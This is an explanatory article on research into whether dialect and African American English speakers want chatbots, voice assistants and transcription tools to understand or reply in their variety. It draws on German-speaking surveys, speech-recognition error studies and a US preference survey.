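# When users want language technology to adapt to their dialect and culture, and when they do not

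## Dialects, standard languages and what adaptation means

Chatbots, voice assistants and translation tools work best in standard languages, such as the English, German or Mandarin used in schoolbooks and official letters. Many of their users speak something else at home. Cultural adaptation means that a system changes its language, manner or content to fit the user's culture, region or dialect. For example, a voice assistant might follow a command spoken in Bavarian, or a chatbot might give an American an oven temperature in Fahrenheit. Researchers have begun to ask users whether they want this. The answers differ between groups and tasks, and often the same person wants adaptation in one setting but not in another.

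### Varieties of a language

Linguists use "variety" as a neutral word for any distinct form of a language. A dialect is a variety tied to a region or group, with its own grammar, words and sounds, and the term implies nothing about quality. The main example here is Bavarian, which *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties* (Pei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes as a group of dialects with over ten million speakers in Bavaria, most of Austria and South Tyrol in northern Italy. *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (Krückl, Blaschke and Plank, 2025) describes some of Bavarian's own rules. Speakers put an article before a person's name and usually put the family name first, so Sepp Huber is *der Huber Sepp*. "For 5 PM tonight" can be *fia fünfe heid auf Nacht*, literally "for five today at night", which is ungrammatical in Standard German. Bavarian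 has no agreed spelling, so two people may write the same sentence differently.

The standard variety of a language is the form that schools teach and officials write. Linguists hold that a variety becomes standard through its social position, not because it is more correct than a dialect. According to the research reviewed in *Versteasch du mi?* (South Tyrolean for "Do you understand me?") by Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), a standard holds across regional borders, has codified norms and counts as the "best" form within its territory. Above all, institutions enforce it, usually as part of building a nation. Kurdish shows how much this depends on politics. Central Kurdish is used in schools, the media and official business, while Laki, which Platzgummer and colleagues list among the Kurdish varieties, has no such support. A dialect feature that looks like a mistake by the rules of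 the standard may also be perfectly regular. In the dialect of Mainz, "we" and "me" are the same word, *mir*, which confuses children when they meet Standard German in kindergarten or primary school, as Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) explain in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*. English similarly uses "you" for both one person and several, which is not considered an error.

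Mass schooling produced the large, fairly uniform body of standard-language text from which language models learn. Dialect speakers do not necessarily want to be rid of the standard. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, South Tyroleans treat the German of Germany as the most prestigious norm but also find it somewhat foreign.

A sociolect is a way of speaking tied to a social group instead of a place. An example is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. In AAE, *she be working* means that she works regularly, whether or not she is working now. The boundary between sociolect and dialect is loose, and many researchers call AAE a dialect.

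Register is the level of formality that suits a situation. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Culture is Everywhere* that in Korea, a work email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. A text message to a friend needs no such opening.

In diglossia, a community keeps one variety for formal purposes and another for everyday talk, and this division stays stable over generations. Large parts of German-speaking South Tyrol fit this description, with dialect at home and among friends and Standard German for most formal writing, although people there now also type dialect on WhatsApp. Code-switching is when an individual moves between languages or varieties, within a conversation or from one setting to another. A hotel owner in Merano code-switches by speaking dialect to the cook and Standard German to a guest from Hamburg.

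Pei and colleagues note that Standard German prevails in formal communication while Bavarian marks regional and cultural identity, and they describe Mandarin and Cantonese in the same terms. So a speaker can judge a machine's choice of variety on two separate grounds, whether it suits the task and whether a machine should use a marker of local identity at all.

### One question, four replies

A system can adapt what it understands, the variety it answers in, its voice, its manner and its content. An example helps to distinguish these. A friend has invited a user for eleven on Sunday morning. The user tells an assistant this, says they plan to arrive at half past ten, and asks *Bin i z'fria?* ("Am I too early?"). The question and its short answer come from a set of parallel English, German and Bavarian sentences that Winkler, Blaschke and Plank compiled in *Indirect Question Answering in English,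 German and Bavarian* (2026); the rest is invented.

| Reply | Question understood? | Variety of the answer | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied with what?" | No, *z'fria* mistaken for *zufrieden* ("satisfied") | Standard German | Useless |
| *Ein bisschen.* ("A little.") | Yes | Standard German | Answers the question |
| *A bissal.* ("A little.") | Yes | Bavarian | Answers the question |
| "A little, but that's good: white sausages have to be eaten before noon." | Yes | Standard German | Answers the question and assumes a Bavarian custom |

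Language software often misunderstands only part of what a user says. A voice assistant has to identify the intent of a command (set a reminder, cancel an alarm) and then the details, such as the time. Krückl and colleagues took small language models trained on English commands and tested them on three sets of Bavarian ones. Their baseline model identified the intent in 73.5% of cases but got the whole command right in only about 15%. An assistant might, for example, correctly identify a request for a reminder but set it for the wrong hour. Additional training on Bavarian text labelled for other tasks helped, and the best-performing approach improved intent recognition by about five percentage points.

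Current chatbots are far better at this, at least in writing. According to Inside IT's *KIs lügen auch auf Schweizerdeutsch* (2026), the vendor Intochat gave five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 50 typical customer messages in Swiss German and in Standard German. The models identified 97.8 to 100% of the key information in the dialect messages, compared with 99.3 to 100% in the standard ones. This was a small test by a company, and it covered only one group of dialects and no speech. Still, a user who types a routine question in a well-known dialect can usually expect a current model to understand it.

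The second and third replies in the table differ only in what the system produces. A system can understand a user's dialect without replying in it. In Intochat's test, five models understood the messages about equally well, but GPT-6 Luna replied in dialect 94% of the time and the other four rarely did. The figures don't show whether those four could not write Swiss German or simply defaulted to the standard. Bui and colleagues measured the two skills separately with entries from a 1966 dictionary of the Mainz dialect. They gave twelve open-weight models a dialect word and asked for its meaning, then gave the meaning and asked for the word. The best score was 6.27% on the first task and 1.51% on the second, whereas the same models averaged about 87% when defining English words. Isolated dictionary words are much harder to understand than a customer's message, which provides context, so the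 scores are better evidence about rare vocabulary than about conversation. German dialect speakers also tend to want systems to understand dialect more than they want them to reply in it.

Answering in Bavarian also means choosing a regional variety. Winkler and colleagues asked 76 dialect speakers to rate ten short answers from 0 to 3 on how much dialect they contained and on how authentic they were, meaning whether the speakers would say them themselves. Nine answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and averaged 1.1 for dialect and 1.4 for authenticity. The tenth, a human translation, scored 2.5 for dialect but only 1.8 for authenticity, and did better among people from the translator's own region. One sentence is thin evidence, but one would expect this pattern, because even good Bavarian comes from a region other than most Bavarians' own. In June 2026, Rudolf Neumaier, the director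 of a Munich heritage association, made the related complaint that AI knew at best a jumble of Bavarian dialects, according to Antenne Bayern's *Künstliche Intelligenz soll Bairisch lernen*. His association has started a three-year project to train AI on local varieties, beginning with recordings from Mittenwald and the area around Mühldorf am Inn.

The fourth reply adapts the content, which requires the system to guess, because dialect is weak evidence about customs. The person who wrote *Bin i z'fria?* may live in Salzburg, or be a vegetarian. In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) use the usual broad definition of culture, the way of life that distinguishes one group from others. They stress that groups can be drawn at any level of detail and that each person belongs to many. No store of facts will cover every combination, so they want systems to recognise when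 a cultural context is unfamiliar. They also note that people who communicate well across cultures explain what the other person may not know and ask about expressions that might mean more than they seem to. An assistant that did this would ask what sort of invitation it was.

Users may also want local content without using the local language. Pei and colleagues wrote questions in Standard German whose answers were in a Bavarian Wikipedia article but missing from the opening section of its German counterpart, such as where the folk dance *Hiatamadl* gets its name. The models they tested did badly on these questions until they were given the Bavarian text. Conversely, someone who writes in Bavarian may be asking about something that isn't specific to Bavaria, such as a tax form.

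The table leaves out voice and manner because they can vary while the rest stays fixed. An assistant could read *Ein bisschen* aloud like a newsreader or with a Munich accent. It could address the user with the familiar *du* or the polite *Sie*, in a warm or brisk tone. Manner is easy to get wrong even when the grammar is flawless. Oh and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that opens with the Korean for "Good question!", which is correct Korean but sounds awkward because saying it is a habit from English conversation.

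### How researchers measure what people want

The simplest method is a usefulness rating. Researchers describe a tool, such as a voice assistant that understands the respondent's dialect, and ask people to rate how useful it would be. This is cheap and can cover many tools at once. However, it measures what people say they want rather than what they do when using a system. Respondents have often never tried the product, and they give up nothing by rating it as useful. Ratings are also hard to compare between countries. Oh and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the middle of the scale while Americans readily gave high scores. A lower average in Japan may therefore reflect how people use the scale rather than lower demand. Comparing two tools rated by the same people is safer, since their rating habits affect both scores.

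A general rating of how much people want adaptation also averages over situations. To tell these apart, researchers can describe a scenario, such as a letter to a landlord or a joke for a cousin, and ask which variety the system should use. The answers show when people want adaptation and when they do not. But the situations are imagined, and respondents who must pick one option can seem more decided than they are.

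In a side-by-side rating, participants read or hear two versions of the same reply and judge them. Reacting to real examples is a clear advantage, but the result depends on how good the dialect version is. If Winkler and colleagues' respondents had seen only the GPT-4o-mini sentences and then been asked whether they wanted answers in Bavarian, a "no" could have meant that they didn't want Bavarian at all or just that they didn't want bad Bavarian. Having native speakers write the dialect version removes much of this problem, but participants then judge better dialect than they would meet in an actual product.

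The remaining method is to observe how much people rely on a system. Participants work on a task while the system makes suggestions, and researchers count how often each participant accepts one instead of deciding alone. This captures behaviour that people may not report or even notice. Reliance is a poor measure of liking, because people can rely on a system whose manner irritates them. More reliance is also no benefit when the suggestion is wrong.

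The results of any of these methods depend on who took part. Winkler and colleagues recruited raters through channels including Discord, WhatsApp and Reddit, and people who volunteer for a dialect survey probably care more about dialect than others in their area do.

Many experiments report their result as an effect size, written *d*. It expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average:

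*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people rate two versions of a chatbot from 1 to 7. The standard version averages 5.0 and the dialect version 4.7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then *d* is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 0.2. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen rating of the standard version is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the dialect version about 56% of the time, compared with about 64% for a *d* of 0.5. Statistical significance concerns whether chance alone could easily have produced the difference, and with enough participants even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

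An effect size compares averages, which can hide disagreement between participants. If half the participants rate the dialect version a point higher than the standard version and the other half rate it a point lower, the averages are equal and *d* is zero, even though every participant had a preference.

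## German dialect speakers on understanding and producing dialect

Most of the evidence that German dialect speakers want systems to understand dialect more than to answer in it comes from one survey. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) asked 327 speakers which language tools should exist for their dialect. The survey ran in September and October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so the results reflect attitudes at that time.

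Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since. Blaschke's April 2026 lecture, *Natürliche Sprachverarbeitung für Dialekte* ("Natural language processing for dialects"), still presented the 2023 figures. The closest to an update is a short questionnaire in *Saar-Voice* (Oberkircher, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), modelled on the earlier survey and given to nine people who were recording sentences in the dialect of Saarbrücken. Eight welcomed the idea of more digital applications for the dialects of the Saarland, and one was neutral. But the respondents were acquaintances of the research team who had volunteered to help build dialect technology, and a question about applications in general can't show whether people prefer dialect input or dialect output.

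### Who took part and what they rated

The 2023 survey ran online for three weeks. In *German Dialect Speakers Needed for Online Survey* (2023), a message to a linguistics mailing list, Blaschke asked readers to pass the link on to any dialect speakers they knew. The team also shared the link by word of mouth, on social media and through dialect and heritage societies. The survey reached 441 people, of whom 327 spoke a dialect and finished the questionnaire.

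Of the dialect speakers surveyed, 72% came from Germany, 14% from Switzerland and 6% from Austria, with a few from places such as Italy and Romania. For 71% the dialect was a mother tongue, and 52% spoke it every day. About a third (35%), whom the researchers call activists, said they actively worked to preserve their dialect, for example as members of a society or by speaking it with their children. The survey counted Low German as a dialect, although it has official status as a regional language.

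The questionnaire briefly defined each type of tool and then gave statements to agree or disagree with, such as "There should be digital assistants that use my dialect when replying to questions/commands." The thirteen statements covered voice assistants, chatbots, transcription, text-to-speech, translation, search engines and spelling checkers. The five answers ranged from "Yes, absolutely" to "No, I don't think this is useful", and respondents could also say that they couldn't judge.

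### The gap between input and output

The table counts the two positive answers as "in favour" and the two negative ones as "against". The gap is the share in favour of the version with dialect input minus the share in favour of the version with dialect output.

| Tool | Dialect in: for / against | Dialect out: for / against | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants | 71% / 20% | 48% / 36% | 23 |
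| Chatbots | 52% / 30% | 34% / 46% | 18 |
| Transcription of spoken dialect | 61% / 26% (into Standard German) | 58% / 32% (into written dialect) | 3 |
| Translation from or into Standard German | 52% / 35% | 37% / 51% | 15 |
| Translation from or into a foreign language | 36% / 49% | 26% / 60% | 10 |
| Search engines | 43% / 42% | – | – |
| Text-to-speech for dialect texts | – | 47% / 35% | – |
| Spelling and grammar checkers | – | 25% / 59% | – |

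Some of these figures come from the team's conference poster, *What language technologies do speakers of German dialects want?* (2024), which gives the full breakdown of answers and sometimes differs from the paper by a percentage point because of rounding. The paper is inconsistent about which translation direction is least popular. In its text, this is translation from dialect into a foreign language, at 25%, but in its own averages and on the poster, translation from a foreign language into dialect ranks last.

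The 23-point gap means that at least about 75 of the 327 respondents favoured an assistant that understands their dialect but not one that answers in it. Assistants that answer in dialect still had more supporters than opponents, but chatbots that do so did not. A third of respondents wanted such chatbots, which is too few to make dialect replies the default but enough to justify offering them as an option.

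In the poster's breakdown, assistants that understand dialect received an average rating of 3.75 out of 5, and assistants that answer in it received 3.14. With a standard deviation of about 1.3, this difference works out to a *d* of a little under 0.5, a medium effect. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for chatbots and about 0.06, a negligible effect, for transcription.

That last number fits poorly with the general claim, because transcription is the cleanest comparison in the survey. Both versions take spoken dialect as input and differ only in their written output. The translation statements swap input and output, and the statement about assistants that reply in dialect doesn't specify what the user speaks. If people simply disliked dialect output, they should have rated dialect transcripts lower as well.

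Whether a tool used speech or text mattered nearly as much as whether it understood or produced dialect. Respondents preferred voice assistants to chatbots by 19 points when the tool understood dialect and by 14 points when it answered in dialect. An assistant that answers in dialect (48%) was almost as popular as a chatbot that understands it (52%). Some of this preference may reflect opinions about particular products, since the questionnaire gave Siri and Alexa as examples of assistants and ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot. People now also talk to ChatGPT aloud, so answers about the two kinds of tool might well be more similar today.

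The low scores for spelling checkers, search and most translation reflect respondents' doubts about dialect versions of these tools, not about the tools themselves. Blaschke and colleagues point to an earlier European survey in which these were the language technologies people used most.

### Low German, Swiss and other speakers

The overall averages do not show the large differences between regions. In Germany and Austria, regiolects, which lie between dialect and standard, have partly replaced the traditional dialects. In Switzerland, dialects have high prestige, and people often use Standard German only for writing (the diglossia described earlier). Low German is spoken in northern Germany and the eastern Netherlands. It is further from Standard German than the other varieties in the survey, has several proposed spelling systems, and is losing speakers.

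The next table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Where a row has two numbers, the first is for the version without dialect output and the second is for the version with it.

| | Low German (58 people) | Other German and Austrian (191) | Swiss (46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant understands / answers in dialect | 3.5 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 3.0 | 4.2 / 3.2 |
| Chatbot understands / answers in dialect | 3.4 / 3.4 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 3.1 / 2.5 |
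| Transcription into Standard German / dialect | 3.1 / 4.0 | 3.4 / 3.1 | 4.1 / 3.7 |
| Dialect should have a standard spelling | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Spelling checker for the dialect | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Swiss respondents show the widest gap between wanting an assistant to understand dialect and wanting it to reply in dialect, a full point on the scale. This is because they want to be understood unusually strongly, with 87% in favour of an assistant that accepts spoken or written Swiss German. Their interest in dialect replies was about the same as that of Germans and Austrians. Low German speakers show practically no gap for either assistants or chatbots.

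Low German speakers also largely explain why the pooled ratings for dialect and Standard German transcripts are nearly equal. They rated dialect transcripts 0.9 points higher than Standard German ones, while the other German and Austrian speakers rated them 0.3 points lower and the Swiss 0.4 points lower. So there is a gap for transcription outside the Low German area too, but it is less than half as large as the gap for assistants.

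One plausible reason it would be smaller is that a transcript contains the speaker's own words. An assistant that replies in Swabian has to come up with Swabian vocabulary and grammar, whereas transcription software only has to write down what a Swabian has said. Text messages were the most common use of written dialect among respondents, and someone who dictates a message to her brother may want it to look the way she talks. The survey did not ask about this, so it remains a guess.

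Low German speakers' enthusiasm for output is probably due partly to the language's shortage of speakers. They agreed much more than others that better technology would make their variety attractive to younger generations, with an average of 4.3, compared with 3.3 for other Germans and Austrians and 2.7 for the Swiss. Software that writes and speaks Low German gives learners more to read and listen to, which is help that Swiss German hardly needs. Low German's written norms probably matter too, since they give a program something to follow. The survey can't separate these explanations. The Low German respondents were also older, and about 70% of them were activists, compared with about 30% of the other Germans and Austrians.

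Activists differed from other respondents mainly in their views on dialect output. They were significantly more in favour of assistants, chatbots and transcripts that produce dialect, and also of spelling checkers and translation. The two groups were about equally in favour of assistants that understand dialect, with the 115 activists averaging 3.7 and the other 212 respondents 3.8.

The survey recruited through heritage societies, which brought in many activists, and including them makes the gap smaller. Without them, the gap for assistants grows from 0.6 to 0.8 points, and the gap for transcription grows from 0.1 to about 0.2. If activists are rarer among dialect speakers in general, as one would expect, the true gap is probably larger than the headline figures.

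Age made little difference, though younger respondents were somewhat keener on assistants and chatbots that understand dialect and on transcription into Standard German. These were among the more popular tools overall.

### Reasons for wanting a standard reply

Today's dialect speakers usually know Standard German as well, so they can understand a reply in it. But when a system misunderstands their dialect, they have to repeat the command or switch to a variety that may feel less natural. One respondent, quoted in Blaschke's 2026 lecture, had seen older people in particular struggle with voice assistants because of their dialect. Apart from people's feelings about dialect, this practical difference may explain much of the gap between demand for technology that understands dialect and demand for technology that produces it.

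Writing habits help explain why typed dialect was less popular than spoken dialect. Many people who speak dialect all day are used to writing in Standard German and do so effortlessly when they type a search. One respondent remarked that anyone who can google presumably knows enough Standard German. *Dialect NLP* (Blaschke, 2025) also paraphrases, in English, a comment that people are used to reading standard texts but not dialect ones. However, some respondents wanted to search for dialect words that have no direct German equivalent.

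The Swiss answers fit diglossia well, in which people speak dialect and write Standard German. Swiss respondents gave 4.1 to software that turns spoken Swiss German into written Standard German, but only 2.4 to search engines for dialect queries. The division isn't strict, however, since about 90% of the Swiss respondents also write their dialect at least occasionally.

Spelling causes trouble of its own. Oberkircher and colleagues list five ways to write the Saarbrücken phrase for "there is", among them *es gebbd*, *es gäbd* and *es gebbt*, and none of them is wrong. Any program that writes the dialect has to pick one. It might seem that speakers would welcome an agreed spelling, but 65% of respondents in the 2023 survey opposed having one for their dialect. Several objected to spelling checkers because they wanted their writing to match the sounds and words of their own local dialect, and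 did not want software to replace these with an arbitrary standard. One wrote that the beauty of writing in dialect lies precisely in the absence of rules. (The nine speakers in Saarbrücken were divided on the matter.)

People who wanted a standard spelling tended to be more in favour of tools that involve written dialect or produce dialect in any form. The rank correlations were modest, ranging from 0.14 to 0.47 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spelling also can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was largest for an assistant that answers aloud, where spelling doesn't apply.

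Dialects are very local, and this matters for speech too. One respondent predicted that many people would always be bothered because they would say things slightly differently themselves. The questionnaire asked how closely replies must match the respondent's own version of the dialect, on a scale from 1 (fully) to 5 (I don't care which version). Speakers of the most traditional dialects averaged 2.7 and speakers of the least traditional ones 3.7. So the people whose speech is furthest from the standard, who might seem the most likely to want dialect output, are also the hardest to satisfy. Better models would not automatically fix this. In the study by Winkler and colleagues, Bavarians rated a human translation, and even that seemed less authentic to people from other areas. A system would have to know which village the user comes from, or learn from the user's own messages.

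Several respondents worried that the output would be inaccurate, and for at least one model this worry was justified. Winkler and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write questions and answers in Bavarian, and in a sample of 100 pairs, 70% of the questions were in Standard German. Other sentences contained a single dialect word or used the wrong auxiliary verb. GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and newer ones can answer in dialect more consistently, as GPT-6 Luna did in Intochat's test with Swiss German, but this doesn't show that they use the dialect well.

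Even accurate dialect output would not satisfy everyone. One respondent wrote, "Too much technology harms my dialect," and added that dialect comes from the heart. This respondent objects to a machine using the dialect at all, and might object more strongly to a flawless imitation.

It is hard to say how common each of these reasons is, because only 25 people commented on assistants and chatbots, and 51 on spelling checkers. People who take the trouble to comment also tend to have strong views.

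### What the answers can and cannot predict

Adler and Ribeiro Silveira (2025) put the share of people in Germany who speak a dialect at 40.7%. The survey's 327 respondents are not a random sample of this population or of Swiss and Austrian speakers. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers did not ask about education, income or gender. The results therefore do not show that 71% of German dialect speakers want an assistant that understands them. The ranking of the tools is more reliable than the percentages because it barely changed when the researchers removed the activists.

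The survey respondents may also be unusually comfortable with written dialect. 63% said they found it easy to read dialect texts by other people, but Oberkircher and colleagues say most dialect speakers don't read dialect very well because they rarely see it in writing. If that is right, the general population would probably be even less interested than these respondents in a chatbot that writes dialect.

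The wording of the statements also makes it harder to tell whether respondents would use the technology themselves. Blaschke and colleagues describe their scale as one of usefulness, but the statements began "There should be…". Someone might agree that there should be an assistant that understands Swabian because his grandmother needs one, and still speak Standard German to his own phone. The researchers considered also asking "Would you use X if it existed?" but decided against it, partly to keep the survey short and partly because they doubted that people could answer accurately. Respondents agreed only moderately, at about 3.6 out of 5, with the general statement "If I find language technology useful, I also use it myself". Just 31% thought that suitable tools would lead them to use their dialect more often.

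At the other end of the scale, "not useful" covers both indifference and hostility. A person who never uses spelling checkers would give the same answer as one who fears that they will destroy local forms. This matters to developers because indifferent people can ignore a tool, while people who expect harm will object to its existence. Blaschke and colleagues suggest that a future survey could use a scale from "harmful" to "useful". It would also help to ask whether people mind dialect replies if they can switch them off.

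Most respondents were rating something they had never used. Only 14% knew of any language technology for their dialect, although about half of the Swiss respondents did. Some of the technology respondents wanted now exists, at least for customers typing routine messages in Swiss German. Using it could raise or lower their ratings. Having one's dialect understood may also have drawbacks that nobody had in mind in 2023. For example, Mainz University's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that language models tend to rate dialect speakers less favourably than speakers of Standard German.

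Experiments with robots give some idea of how people react when they actually hear technology speak dialect. In *Ick bin een Berlina* (2024), the Potsdam psychologist Katharina Kühne and colleagues showed 120 German speakers a 31-second video of a small humanoid robot talking about a Picasso painting. Some participants heard it speak Standard German and others the Berlin dialect. The same man recorded both versions, which addresses the concern about inaccurate dialect. On average, participants found the robot equally trustworthy and competent either way, according to a summary by the University of Potsdam (2025). But among those who heard the dialect, people who said they spoke it well trusted the robot more than people who did not.

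So good dialect output can appeal to speakers of that dialect, even though many respondents in the 2023 survey were lukewarm about it. The experiment is limited evidence for this because its participants came from a university's volunteer pool and numbered fewer than the planned 136. Trusting a museum guide for half a minute is also different from wanting one's phone to speak dialect every day.

People may also react differently to dialect when a synthetic voice speaks it. *Ick bin een Berlina* describes a 2022 online experiment by Steinhaeusser and colleagues with a hotel robot that spoke either Standard German or the local Franconian dialect. The dialect did not affect how well people accepted the robot. Dialect speakers tended to be more negative about the dialect version, though this was not statistically significant. The robot used text-to-speech software, and Franconian speakers may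 have noticed more of its mistakes.

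## Black Americans on when a chatbot should use African American English

Blaschke and colleagues asked the same German speakers about both dialect input and dialect output. Researchers in the United States have mostly studied input. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, by Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, reviews 44 publications on fairness in speech technology for AAE speakers and other groups. The main evidence on when a chatbot should itself write AAE is a single survey from 2025. None of the studies below asked the same people about both input and output, so there is no American measurement to compare with the gap between the two among German speakers.

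### Changing one's speech for a machine

Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, worked with 30 Black adults aged 50 and over from lower-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Detroit. The participants kept a diary of health questions for five days, discussed them with the researchers, and then asked a Google Home smart speaker similar questions. Many had expected it not to understand them. Some avoided *gonna* and *wanna*, or words closer to AAE such as *fixin*, and some flattened their tone of voice. One compared this to code-switching and added, "We do it all the time." When the speaker still failed, participants often gave up on the question and asked about something else.

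Some of the failures had nothing to do with dialect. All but two participants had trouble waking the device, for instance because they said "Hi Google" instead of "Hey Google". The device also cut people off. When one participant mentioned being borderline diabetic and asked about prevention, it stopped listening before the word "prevention" and gave general information about glucose intolerance. Harrington and colleagues think cultural background explains more of the breakdowns than age does. But they had no white participants of the same age for comparison, and the failed queries they quote contain few obvious AAE features. The study is better evidence of how much effort people put into being understood than of why the device misunderstood them.

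Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African Americans document their use of voice technology for two weeks. Twenty-eight said they had changed the way they talk to get better results. This is weak evidence about Black users in general, because the team screened 1,865 people and chose participants who believed that errors happened because of how they spoke. Twenty were bothered by having to adjust, and five felt self-conscious. A young woman from Baltimore objected that she had to "change how I speak and who I am, just to talk to technology". Even in this group, people disagreed about the cause. Of the 28 who had changed their speech, 15 agreed that they had to adjust because the technology doesn't understand people of their race, and eight strongly disagreed.

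Newswise (2024) reported an experiment by Michelle Cohn and colleagues with 19 Black adults who had all had problems with voice technology. The participants asked the same questions as if speaking to a voice assistant, to someone they knew and to a stranger. They spoke more slowly and with less variation in pitch to the imagined assistant. Speakers of mainstream varieties also slow down for devices, but the experiment included none, so it can't show whether AAE speakers adjust more than others do.

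Adjusting one's speech takes work even when it succeeds. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, cite Cunningham and others (2024), who describe it as invisible labour that leaves people frustrated and alienated. Harrington's participants complained that a device they had to prepare for was no longer quick. One wanted an answer "right then", and having to work out the phrasing first defeated the purpose.

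### Error rates then and now

Engineers measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2020 study that tested five major commercial speech recognition systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as wide when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it came mainly from pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. Harrington's participants spoke to a device from this period.

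Scott and colleagues' own test produced a smaller gap, 20% against 15%, averaged over four commercial systems. However, they ran it in 2022 with only four speakers per group, who read single words inside the sentence "write ___ today". Such speech is much easier to transcribe than conversation and contains no AAE grammar.

More recent work suggests that the gap has persisted across several generations of software. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found no reliable decline in the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents, a category broader than AAE. Some new systems did far worse on a minority accent than the ones before them. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tested five models on 10,036 utterances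 from interviews with 223 speakers. It examined two features of AAE, simplified word endings, as when *test* sounds like *tes'*, and the omission of *is* or *are*, as in *She happy*. A missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than a simplified ending did, which mostly affected only the word it occurred in. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

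A Black user today can therefore expect fewer errors than in 2020, but probably still more than a white user gets. How much this matters depends on the task, because a chatbot can sometimes work out a misheard word from context. The measure also counts some changes that don't affect the meaning. If someone says *She happy* and the software writes "She is happy", the added word counts as an error.

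Whether she would want that *is* in her transcript may depend on what she is writing. She might find it irritating in a text to her sister but be glad of it in a letter to her bank. Mengesha and colleagues listed this question as a topic for future research. The German survey asked about transcripts, and the answers differed by region.

### Seven settings, five answers

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English a language model should use in seven situations. They recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and required them to live in the US and be familiar with AAE, but not to speak it every day. Respondents were 34 years old on average, most had at least some college education, and about half had grown up in the South.

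In two of the situations, the model autocompletes the user's own email or text message. In the others, it addresses the user, acting as a household, personal or professional assistant, a customer service chatbot, or an avatar on an educational platform. Respondents chose one answer for each situation. The model could always use SAE (which the researchers call Mainstream U.S. English), always use AAE, detect the user's variety and adapt to it, or offer a switch. Respondents could also say they had no preference, as long as the system is effective.

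| Situation | Always SAE | User switch | Automatic detection | Always AAE | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email autocomplete | 72 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Customer service chatbot | 43 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Educational avatar | 40 | 36 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Professional assistant | 35 | 39 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 35 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| Household assistant | 27 | 32 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
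| Text message autocomplete | 22 | 34 | 34 | 7 | 7 |

The first and last rows are the most useful to compare because the tool does the same job in both and only the kind of message changes. Of the 104 people, 72 wanted only SAE for emails and 22 wanted only SAE for texts, so at least 50 insisted on SAE in emails but not in texts. This is direct evidence that the same person can want adaptation in one setting and refuse it in another.

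Few people wanted AAE all the time. Even for household assistants, where it was most popular, only 20 people chose it, while 27 wanted SAE only. But email was the only use for which a majority wanted SAE only. The number of people who accepted at least the possibility of AAE, by choosing a switch, automatic detection or AAE throughout, ranged from 50 for customer service to 75 for texts.

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans favour choice and autonomy. The counts support this for the three assistants, where the switch was the most popular answer, and for texts, where it tied with automatic detection. For email, customer service and education, the most popular answer was SAE only. Across all seven situations, there were 269 answers for SAE only and 219 for the switch, but without email the totals are 197 and 198. Choosing the switch also gives little idea of how much AAE a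 person wants, since some people would turn it on at once and others may just think it should exist for those who want it.

Automatic detection was much more popular for text messages than for anything else. This makes sense, because an autocomplete tool only has to continue in the style the user has just typed. An assistant that detects AAE and answers in it is doing something more personal, since it is acting on a conclusion about who the user is.

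Even in a random sample of 104 Black Americans, sampling error could shift a share by almost ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences, such as 40 versus 36 for the educational avatar, mean little. The customer service result is harder to interpret because the chatbot in that scenario had already greeted the user in AAE, and respondents had to say how it should continue. Some may have been reacting to a company presuming to use AAE first, and might have felt differently about a chatbot that used it only after they did.

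These stated preferences also need not match how far people rely on advice in AAE when they actually receive it.

### Formality, discrimination and the person reading

Sandoval and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to formality, because people associate SAE with professionalism and efficiency. This fits what respondents said about their own speech. When asked where they prefer to use AAE, their most common answer was at social gatherings, at family gatherings and with friends, but not at work or school. The next most common answer added work and school, so respondents didn't all follow the same rule.

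Formality alone could lead people to want dialect in texts more than in emails, as it does among the Swiss, even though their dialects are prestigious. AAE speakers also have reason to be cautious because others have long penalised them for using it.

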